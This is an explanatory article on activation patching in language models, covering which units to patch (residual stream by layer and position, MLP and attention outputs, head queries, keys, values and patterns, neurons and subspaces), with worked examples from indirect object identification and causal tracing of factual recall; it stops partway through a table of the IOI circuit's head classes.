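# Which part of a language model to patch: layers, token positions, attention heads, neurons and subspaces

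## What a patch replaces

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a neural network produce a given output. The experimenter runs a trained model on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, use it mostly on language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as terms for the same technique or close variants.

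In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda writes that the copied part can range from the model's whole state at one word, across all layers, to one neuron in one layer at one word. The choice of part determines what a positive result can mean, and it rests on assumptions about how the model stores information.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the work on patching uses GPT-2 Small, a transformer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position, and twelve layers then add to it in turn. Each layer has an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each part takes a rescaled copy of the current stream as input and adds its output to the stream.

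Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector at a position is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library for experiments of this kind, notes that the sum can be split further into the contributions of single attention heads and neurons. A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

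Attention moves information between positions. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads in each layer, 144 in all. At every position, a head computes three vectors of 64 entries from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head multiplies the weighted average of the values by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. Because heads use only the current and earlier positions, a change at one token cannot affect the positions before it.

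The MLP works on each position separately. One matrix expands the 768 entries to 3,072, a nonlinear function acts on each entry individually, and a second matrix brings the result back to 768. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation.

### One patch, step by step

The usual test bed is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace how GPT-2 Small picks a name. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The repetition of "John", the subject, marks it as the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)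 adopted the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and the model sometimes fails; GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of the prompts right.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject at the last position. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56. Since a difference of logits is also a difference of log probabilities, this corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model can still give the wrong answer, because a third token can outscore both names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports a positive logit difference on about 99% of its IOI test prompts, but a model accuracy of about 91%.

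The logit difference cancels out anything that raises the logits of both names equally, such as a component that promotes names in general. It can also detect effects that a probability misses. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on another task, completing a span of years with a later year. When the prompts differed in one token, the logit difference identified five heads as important, while the probability identified only three of them.

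TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* supplies a pair of prompts for a single patch. Both begin "After John and Mary went to the store". The base prompt continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", so its answer is "Mary". The source prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so its answer is "John". The logit difference, "John" minus "Mary", is −2.738 on the base run and 4.276 on the source run.

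The experimenter runs the source prompt and saves its activations, then chooses a site, say the residual stream at one token at the start of one layer. Next comes the base prompt. The run goes ahead as normal up to the chosen site, where the saved source vector takes the place of the base vector. Everything downstream then computes its output afresh from the altered state. To make results comparable, the experimenter usually rescales the new logit difference:

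recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the output unchanged, and a recovery of 1 means it made the output match the source run's. Values below 0 or above 1 can occur.

Two results for this pair can be predicted without an experiment. The prompts differ in one token, the second mention of a name. Replacing the vector at that token before the first layer makes the model in effect process the source prompt, so the logit difference goes from −2.738 to 4.276 and recovery is exactly 1. Replacing the vector at "store" in any layer changes nothing, because "store" comes before the differing token and so has the same vector in both runs. Patches at other layers and positions are more informative. When TransformerLens patched every layer and position in turn, nearly all of the effect was at the second mention of the name in the early layers and at the final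 token in the late ones, with the shift around layers 7 and 8.

Patching smaller units has more partial effects. Wang and colleagues patched only the outputs of four heads in those two layers. The average logit difference (right name minus wrong) fell from 3.55 to −0.99 when the source prompts had the first two names in the opposite order, and to −3.16 when the source prompts repeated the other name in the second clause. The heads and base prompts were the same in both cases.

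Heimersheim and Nanda therefore stress that a patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts, not what they share, such as being in English or calling for a name. The "John gave"/"Mary gave" pair changes both which name is the indirect object and where that name appears in the first clause. Comparing "John and Mary … John" with "Mary and John … Mary" changes the name but keeps the indirect object in second place, so those patches trace the name and not its position. Nanda adds that patching between such prompts shows where information about the repeated name travels, but not what the model computes from it along the way.

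The direction of copying also matters. Many papers call the prompt with the intended behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted", and either can serve as the base. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether a unit is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the unit is necessary for it. Suppose the output is right only if components A and B both carry the right signal. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the output, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone fixes the output and corrupting A alone doesn't break it. An experimenter who copies in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters. The direction makes less difference in the IOI pair above, because the two prompts mirror each other.

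### One formula for every unit

Whatever the unit, the arithmetic at the site is the same. Let h_base be the activation vector there in the base run and h_source the corresponding vector in the source run. The patched vector is

h_patched = h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base)

Here P is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying by Pᵀ gives the difference between the two runs along each column, and multiplying by P turns those values back into a vector of the original size. The patch thus replaces the part of the base state that lies along the columns of P with the same part of the source state, and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov and colleagues write subspace patches in this form, and whole-state and neuron patches are special cases of it.

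If P is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to h_source and the patch replaces the whole state. If P is a single coordinate axis, the patch replaces one entry of the vector. This is a neuron patch when the vector holds the hidden activations of an MLP, and using several axes patches a set of neurons. If the columns of P are arbitrary directions, typically learned by an optimiser, the result is a subspace patch. The number of columns is the number of dimensions replaced, which is 768 for a whole residual-stream vector in GPT-2 Small and one for a neuron or a single direction.

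The site and P are separate choices. For example, when patching one attention head's output, P is the identity matrix and the site holds only that head's vector.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly more general version. It applies an invertible matrix to the state, swaps some of the transformed entries, then undoes the transformation. This matches the formula above when the matrix is a rotation, and it is ordinary coordinate patching when there is no transformation.

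A state with two entries shows how patching different units can give different results. The state is (2, 1) in the base run and (4, 5) in the source run, so the difference is (2, 4). Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 adds only the part of the difference that lies along that direction. This part has length 6/√2 and equals the vector (3, 3), so the patched state is (5, 4). The table lists the other patches, along with two quantities that later layers might depend on.

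| Patch | Column(s) of P | Patched state | Sum of entries | First entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 5) | 9 | 4 |
| First neuron | (1, 0) | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Second neuron | (0, 1) | (2, 5) | 7 | 2 |
| Diagonal | (1, 1)/√2 | (5, 4) | 9 | 5 |
| Other diagonal | (1, −1)/√2 | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the rest of the model depends only on the sum of the two entries. The diagonal patch then moves the output all the way to the source value, even though neither entry of the patched state matches its value in either run. Patching either neuron alone moves the output part of the way. Someone who patched one neuron at a time would correctly report that both neurons contribute, but would miss that the output depends only on their sum.

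Now suppose the rest of the model uses only the first entry. The first-neuron patch sets that entry to 4, its source value. The diagonal patch sets it to 5, a value that neither run produced, because it carries over a difference from the unused second entry. The same arithmetic lets some subspace patches act through pathways that are dormant on ordinary inputs.

Patching neurons can also produce states that the model does not normally produce. In the example, (4, 1) occurred in neither run. Grant and colleagues consider states that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If a patch combines the first coordinate of a source at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of a base at (0, r), the patched state is (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that enough coordinate patches will produce states outside the original region for any shape except a box with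 sides parallel to the axes. Such a patch may still be informative if the later layers respond to the new state much as they would to an ordinary one.

The formula also shows why a null result is hard to interpret. A patch has no effect if the two runs do not differ along the columns of P, or if nothing later in the model responds to a change along them. Makelov and colleagues treat the difference between the runs and the later response as two separate requirements for a patch to work. An experimenter who sees no change in the logit difference cannot tell which requirement failed.

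### The unit as a hypothesis

Choosing P means guessing how the model stores information. Patching neurons assumes that individual coordinates of the vector are meaningful. Patching a subspace assumes that the relevant quantity lies along one or more directions, which need not align with any coordinate. Patching the whole state requires neither assumption, but it doesn't show how the information is arranged within the state.

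The case for patching single coordinates of the residual stream is weak. If you rotated its 768 axes and adjusted every connected matrix to match, the model would produce the same outputs, ignoring details of the rescaling step. Nothing in the architecture therefore makes entry 300 a more natural unit than a mixture of entries. But the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron axes would change what the model computes. This is some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, though it doesn't guarantee that they are.

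Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so patching one neuron copies all of them at once. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that mixes many neurons. The overlap causes little interference because few features are present at the same time. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart. A feature with strength 1 then also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two directions.

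Superposition complicates both kinds of fine-grained patch. If a feature is spread over a hundred neurons, patching one of them moves only a fraction of the feature. Patching along the feature's direction moves all of it, but also picks up interference from neighbouring features. In the three-feature case, suppose the source run contains only the second feature and the base run contains none. A patch along the first feature's direction then writes −0.5 of the first feature into the base run, even though neither run contains it.

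A narrow set of prompts can hide the other things a component responds to. If a neuron responds both to a repeated name and to some pattern in computer code, IOI prompts will reveal only its response to names, and patching it may seem to affect nothing else.

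## Patching the residual stream by layer and token position

Experimenters usually start with the residual stream because it carries everything one layer passes to the next. Patching the whole state at each layer and token position in turn maps where the difference between two prompts travels.

### The sweep and its heat map

A sweep goes as follows.

1. Choose pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens and different answers.
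2. Save the source run's residual stream at every layer and position.
3. Patch the saved vectors into the base run one at a time and record the recovery, at a cost of one run per cell.
4. Average each cell over the prompt pairs and draw the grid, with layers on one axis and positions on the other.

Two papers can give the same cell different layer numbers, because the vector that leaves layer 15 is the same one that enters layer 16. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches both the vector that enters a layer and the vector that leaves it.

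The experimenter knows the values of some cells in advance, so these cells are good for checking the code but provide no information about the model. Recovery is 0 at every position before the first differing token, as with "store" in the IOI example. Recovery is 1 at the last token after the last layer, because the model computes the logits from that vector alone.

Patching usually has its effect at the word that differs between the prompts in early layers and at the final token in late layers, as in the TransformerLens results on IOI. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same shift for models such as OLMo-2-13B, on prompts like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the answer is "linguist".

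The shift occurs because a vector at an early position can affect the answer only through attention heads in later layers. Once the last head that uses the vector has read it, patching it has no effect. Patching the final token starts to have an effect at the layer where the information arrives there. Because the information then stays in the stream, a long run of strong cells usually reflects a single transfer at the earliest layer of the run. The change from one layer to the next is therefore more useful than the size of any one cell. In a number-comparison task, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) patched the last token at layers 18 to 22 and found that recovery rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55. It then searched that layer for the heads responsible.

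### Carried information and newly written information

A strong cell shows that the deciding information passes through that position at that layer, but not that the layer computed it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output restores the answer, even though the head is essential to the circuit, because the saved output already includes the head's effect. Similarly, a residual vector taken from layer 15 includes the results of all earlier layers.

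A well-chosen pair of prompts can show whether a model computes an answer at a token position or copies it there from elsewhere. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" A sweep over 4,096 pairs showed the answer at the last token from about layer 18, but this didn't establish where the model had computed it. They then patched the last token at layer 15, for example from "two days after Monday" (the source) into "five days after Thursday" (the base). In 81% of such cases, the model added the source's number of days to the base's weekday, which here gives "Saturday". The correct answers to the source and base prompts are "Wednesday" and "Tuesday". The number had therefore reached the last token before the weekday did, and the model combined the two there.

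They could not isolate the weekday in the same way, because the number reaches the last token first and patching the whole state there copies both. Instead, they inferred the weekday's arrival from patches to its own token, which stopped working after layer 17.

The experimenter can also patch only what a layer adds to the stream. If patching the attention output at a position changes the answer, the difference probably came from an earlier token, though heads can also read their own position. If patching an MLP's output changes the answer, the MLP added something at that position that later layers use. This may be a new fact that the MLP retrieved, or it may only repeat what attention brought in a layer earlier.

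Patching the output of a single layer or head tends to have a small effect, because it replaces only one of the many terms that add up to the residual stream. If twelve layers each supply a twelfth of the difference between the clean and corrupted streams, and the model's output depends on the total, no single patch recovers more than a twelfth. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* found that writing one head's output into a corrupted stream had almost no effect. The paper therefore also restored the stream at the previous layer, and showed the effect of that restoration alone as a baseline.

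### Complete and partial cuts

Patching the residual stream at every position of one layer always gives a recovery of exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a site a complete cut. Everything computed after the cut depends only on the states at the cut and on things both runs share, such as the weights and the position indices, so when all the states at the cut come from the source run, the output matches the source run's. The last block's output at the last position is also a complete cut.

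Patching the residual stream at every position is therefore a useful test of the code, but it can't show which parts of the model matter. For this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice. Patches of attention or MLP outputs don't have this problem, because the residual stream carries the base run's information past them even when the patch covers every position.

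The identity requires prompts of equal length whose positions line up, and layers that each read only the states from the layer before. Qwen3-VL, which takes video as well as text, breaks the second condition by adding image features inside each of its first three layers. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) shuffled the frames of videos and patched in activations from the unshuffled run. When only the input of layer 0 was patched, the model still added shuffled features at layers 1 and 2, so the experiment also included a patch that covered all three layers.

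Most published maps patch one position at a time. This replaces only part of what the output depends on, because the other positions still hold base states. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, the base prompt is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source prompt replaces the adjective and the verb with negative ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. By layer 10, patching the verb moved it only 9% of the way.

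Patching only some of the positions in a layer can also restore more than 100% of the total effect. On the same task in Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions together restored 120.3% at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The lower ends of the confidence intervals were at least 104%, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Patching the whole layer must restore 100%, so adding the remaining positions to the patch lowers recovery by about 20 points. When those positions stay in their base states, the model runs on a mixture of states that neither prompt produces, and this mixture shifts the answer further than the source prompt does. Pythia-410m was the only one of seven models to exceed 100%, so the effect may be uncommon. Still, a single cell's recovery can exceed 100%, and two cells' recoveries need not add up to the recovery from patching both.

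### Causal tracing

The best-known maps of this kind are about factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they called causal tracing to investigate where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts such as which city the Space Needle is in. The source run uses the ordinary prompt. The base run uses the same prompt, but with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Each patch copies part of the source run's state into the base run.

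They averaged over 1,000 facts the model knew, with ten noise samples for each. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, which they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The indirect effect of a state is how much that probability rises when the patch restores the state.

| What the patch restores | Token position | Layers restored at once | Peak average indirect effect (points) |
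|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Last token of the subject | 1 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | 10 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the subject | 10 | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | 10 | about 8.0 |

The effect of patching the residual stream peaked at layer 15. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the last token of the prompt, just before the prediction, but the strong effects at the last token of the subject were a new finding. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then used this account to choose which weights to edit.

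A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the role of the MLPs than the map does. Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at one layer while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that a clean early state affects the output only through the middle MLPs, and that a clean later state already contains what they add. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

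Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. The best fixed window of MLP layers raised the probability to 15.0%, but choosing the best window separately for each prompt raised it to 23.6%. Picking the maximum for each prompt inflates the second number somewhat, but individual traces do differ. For "Windows Media Player", the deciding lookup happened at "Windows", not at the last word. For the prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on "Madame".

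The map also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* repeated their MLP experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, but replaced the subject with a similar one (the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum), and the clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects. Noise can put the model in a state that never occurs with ordinary text, so the flatter map from replacing subjects is probably the better guide to normal processing.

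The results also depended on the metric. When the subject was replaced, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The evidence for a special role of the last subject token is therefore weaker than the original map suggests.

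Meng and colleagues found similar maps in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, though attention had a larger effect in the first layers at the last subject token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) tested this in GPT-J by freezing attention and MLP outputs in turn, and concluded that attention was not an important route for the fact itself. Its early effect probably came from combining the tokens of the subject's name.

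Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models and drew the opposite conclusion for some of them. GPT and Llama models showed the early MLP effects, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had the larger effect. Freezing those attention layers made little difference, just as in GPT-J. Choe and colleagues attributed this to a weakness of freezing. They then used a harsher test, setting the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, and found that early attention mattered more than the MLPs. This result doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because a model that can't assemble a name can't recall facts about it either.

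### Patching a window of layers

Meng and colleagues patched ten layers at once because restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses a smaller window, restoring five adjacent MLP layers by default.

Patching a window of layers might just add up small single-layer effects that are real but hard to see. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested this on GPT-2 XL, using noise and measuring probability as in the original experiment. It compared the effect of patching a window's layers jointly to the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

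The paper suggests two reasons for the gap. Patching several layers together stops corrupted information from re-entering through the layers in between. The layers may also do something jointly that none can do alone, such as giving the right answer a large boost. Only the second reason would describe how the model normally works, and the comparison can't be used to distinguish between the two.

Patching a window of layers also makes the effect harder to locate. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, a window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22. If only one layer produced the effect, ten neighbouring windows would include it and the map would show a broad plateau, much as it would if many layers contributed. Plotting the whole window's effect at its central layer therefore suggests a more precise location than the experiment supports. The paper recommends patching single layers first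 and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

Patching a window of layers also relies on the important layers being adjacent, and they may not be. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal set of layers that must process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

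The researchers began with the earliest layer whose output at the name they could copy into all later layers without changing the answer, which was layer 9 in the Merkel example. They then tried to skip earlier layers by feeding the output of one kept layer directly into the next and giving the skipped layers the activations for another name, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Sending Merkel's starting vectors straight to layer 5 failed, but sending them to layer 4 worked, and from there the search could jump to layer 8.

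Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one other set of layers that worked, usually deeper and larger. The search gives layers inputs they don't normally receive, so these alternatives show what the model can do, not necessarily what it does on an ordinary prompt. Even so, a smooth band in a heat map is poor evidence that every layer in it contributes.

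### Matching positions between prompts

A sweep compares position 7 in one prompt with position 7 in another, which makes sense only if the two tokens have the same role in their prompts. Using prompts from a single template can guarantee this. Otherwise the experimenter has to decide which positions correspond.

A simple way to handle phrases of different lengths is to divide the sentence into regions, such as the subject and the verb, and patch the last token of each. Tanyel and Ayvaz do this for their maps. This will miss the important token when it comes first, as in "Windows Media Player".

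*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* matches token positions between long, structured prompts by aligning their section headings and interpolating between them. If two headings are at positions 10 and 20 in the source and at positions 12 and 26 in the base, position 15 in the source maps to position 19 in the base, because each is halfway between the headings. The headings match exactly, but a word between them may be matched with an unrelated word.

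When two prompts contain the same material in a different order, states can be matched by content rather than by position. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) took maths problems that a model solved in their original form but failed when the words were reordered, and patched states from the original into the corresponding positions of the reordered version. The experiment grouped words into categories such as subject, verb, number, unit and punctuation, and human annotators checked the labels. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* likewise matched each frame of a shuffled video with the same frame's activations from the unshuffled run.

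In GPT-2, a state copied to a new position carries traces of its original position vector. Qwen3-VL applies position information when attention computes its queries and keys, so a moved state takes on its new position at that step. Even there, the state reflects the input that preceded it in the source run.

### What summing over positions hides

Patching a component at all positions, or summing its effects over them, avoids the matching problem. Automatic methods often do this to find a circuit, a subset of a model's components and the connections between them (edges) that is enough to perform a task. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors that summing can cause. An edge that scores +10 at one position and −10 at another totals zero and drops out of the circuit. An edge that scores 1 at each of twelve positions outranks an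 edge that scores 10 at the one position where it matters.

They measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 Small by ranking the edges in different ways and comparing the top 1%. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top edges, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. The rank correlation was 0.760 between the rankings with and without cancellation, and 0.985 between subsets. Scoring each edge by its total instead of by its strongest position changed 17.5% of the top edges, compared with 3.6% between subsets. About one in six of the top edges therefore depends on whether scores are summed across positions, a choice that many experimenters make without noticing.

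Their alternative scores every edge separately at each position, using a gradient-based estimate of the patching effect. This includes edges between positions. An attention head at one token receives a key and a value from each earlier token, and each of these gets its own score. To combine prompts of different lengths, they label spans of text by role and add up the scores within each span. For example, "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the subject of "The … lasted from".

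Haklay and colleagues tested this on IOI, on completing a span of years with a later year, and on a benchmark of gender bias in interpreting pronouns. They used GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, with 500 prompts for finding each circuit and 500 for testing it. They measured how often the circuit alone predicted the same token as the full model. Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position, and orders of magnitude fewer on the year task. Part of this advantage comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position must include each of its edges at every position.

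The choice of spans affected the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed spans about as good as the human-designed ones when it also received a gradient-based indication of which tokens mattered. On the year task, it then split the starting year into its first two and last two digits, as the human designers had. Without this information, it treated all four digits as one span, and small circuits matched the full model less well. The method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. The method sums the scores within a span, so opposite effects there can still cancel.

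Position-specific scores can also show where information comes from. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces how words like "not" affect the final token. At each layer, it isolates the negation words' contribution to the final token's attention output by summing their attention-weighted values over all heads. It then patches only that contribution between the original and negated prompts. The attention weights keep their original sizes, so an effect can mean that the final token attends more to the negation words, that those words carry different information, or both.

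## Patching attention heads and their queries, keys, values and patterns

Attention heads move information between tokens, so they are the natural components to patch next once a residual-stream sweep has shown where a transfer happens. An experimenter can patch where a head attends separately from what it copies.

### What each patch changes

Let x_t be the rescaled residual stream at position t. The head's query, key and value are:

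q_t = W_Q x_t,  k_s = W_K x_s,  v_s = W_V x_s

The scores, the attention pattern a and the head's output follow from these:

score(t, s) = q_t · k_s / √d

a(t, s) = softmax of score(t, s) over all s ≤ t

output at t = W_O Σ_s a(t, s) v_s

Here d is the number of entries in a query.

| Patch | What changes in the head |
|---|---|
| Output at t | Everything the head writes at t |
| Pattern at t | The weights from t, with the base run's values |
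| Query at t | The scores from t, against the base run's keys |
| Key at s | The score of s, from s and every later position |
| Value at s | What s and every later position copy from s |

Patching a head's pattern or its query changes where the head attends. A pattern patch copies the attention weight at each position, so it makes sense only when the positions in the two prompts correspond. A patched query is matched with the base run's keys, so the head can attend to a token that the source prompt doesn't contain.

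In this example, a head reads two tokens. Each value is a single number, the amount the head would add to the logit difference if it attended only to that token. The keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both the base and source runs. If we skip the division by √d, the base query of (2, 0) gives scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The source query of (0, 2) gives scores of 0 and 2, and so weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

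| Patch | Weights | Values | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88, 0.12 | 4, 1 | 3.64 |
| Pattern or query | 0.12, 0.88 | 4, 1 | 1.36 |
| Both values | 0.88, 0.12 | 2, 6 | 2.48 |
| Whole output | 0.12, 0.88 | 2, 6 | 5.52 |

Patching the pattern or the values alone lowers the contribution, by different amounts, but patching the whole output raises it. The head multiplies attention weights by values, so the effects of the two partial patches don't add up to the effect of the full patch. Patching the keys would change nothing here because they are the same in both runs.

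Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found a similar division in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. Each image was a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the question asked for the letter in one of the shapes. The source run used a different image and question from the base run. When they patched the queries of 32 heads at the token just before the answer, the model used the source run's panel position and gave the base image's letter there in 74.0% of cases. When they instead patched the values that these heads read from the image, the model used the base run's panel position and gave the source image's letter there in 93.7% of cases.

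### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input of everything downstream, so it can show that the head matters without showing which later head uses its output, or whether that head uses it in its query, key or value. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. To test whether a sender head affects a receiver head's query, the experimenter follows these steps.

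1. Run the base and source prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the base prompt again with the sender's output from the source run, holding all other heads at their base outputs. Let the MLPs and rescaling steps respond as usual.
3. Record the receiver's query in this run. It differs from the base query only because of the sender.
4. Run the base prompt once more with nothing held fixed, and replace the receiver's query with the recorded one. Everything after it responds normally.
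5. Compare the logit difference with that of the base run.

The same steps work for keys and values. For a head's direct effect on the answer, the receiver is the final residual vector. Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks routes through a third head, but the sender can still affect the receiver through MLPs. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrower version that also excludes the MLPs, by subtracting the sender's base output from the receiver's input and adding the sender's source output. The two versions can give different results for a sender whose signal passes through an MLP.

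*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. The extended method duplicates every part of the model that feeds several later parts, so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Researchers then give the base prompt to the paths they hypothesize are important and the source prompt to all others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

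Induction heads continue repeated sequences. After "Nathan" has appeared once, such a head helps predict "athan" after a new "N". On the standard account, the query carries the current token, the value carries the token to copy, and the key carries the token before that one, supplied by a head in an earlier layer. One test of this account used two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. A score of 100% meant the account preserved the model's loss on every token, and 0% meant it did no better than treating both heads as irrelevant.

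| Hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With extra paths through first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The extra paths let first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens. They improved the account a good deal for values and queries but barely for keys, which suggests that the keys also depend on earlier context. Even with these paths, the account explained less than half of the heads' effect when it had to hold for values, queries and keys at once.

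### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer in GPT-2 Small. Their base prompts were ordinary IOI sentences, such as the one with "Mary" as the answer and "John" as the repeated name. Their source prompts had three unrelated names, none repeated. They label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

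Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the last token. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three heads attend to the indirect object, "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed name vectors through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

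To find out why name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues path-patched every earlier head into the name movers' queries at the last token. They chose the queries because the values seemed only to copy names, and the key at "Mary" was unlikely to be the cause, since the model computes it before it reaches the second "John". Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 markedly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four paths together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". These heads therefore normally reduce attention to the repeated name, and the paper calls them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

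These are the four heads from the earlier example, where the effect of a patch depended on the source prompt. Wang and colleagues varied the repeated name and its position separately to find out what information the heads' outputs carry.

| Repeated name in the source prompt | Same position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

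They approximated the results as 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where position is 1 or −1, and name is 1, 0 or −1 for the same, a random or the other name. The position of the repeated name has more than twice the effect of the name itself. The position signal is spread over several heads, and Makelov and colleagues later used it as a test case for learned subspaces.

Repeating the procedure on the inputs of the S-inhibition heads, and then on the inputs of the heads found there, gave a circuit of 26 heads.

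| Class | Heads | Main attention | Path that revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Last token to "Mary" | To the logits |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token to "Mary" | To the logits, with the opposite sign |
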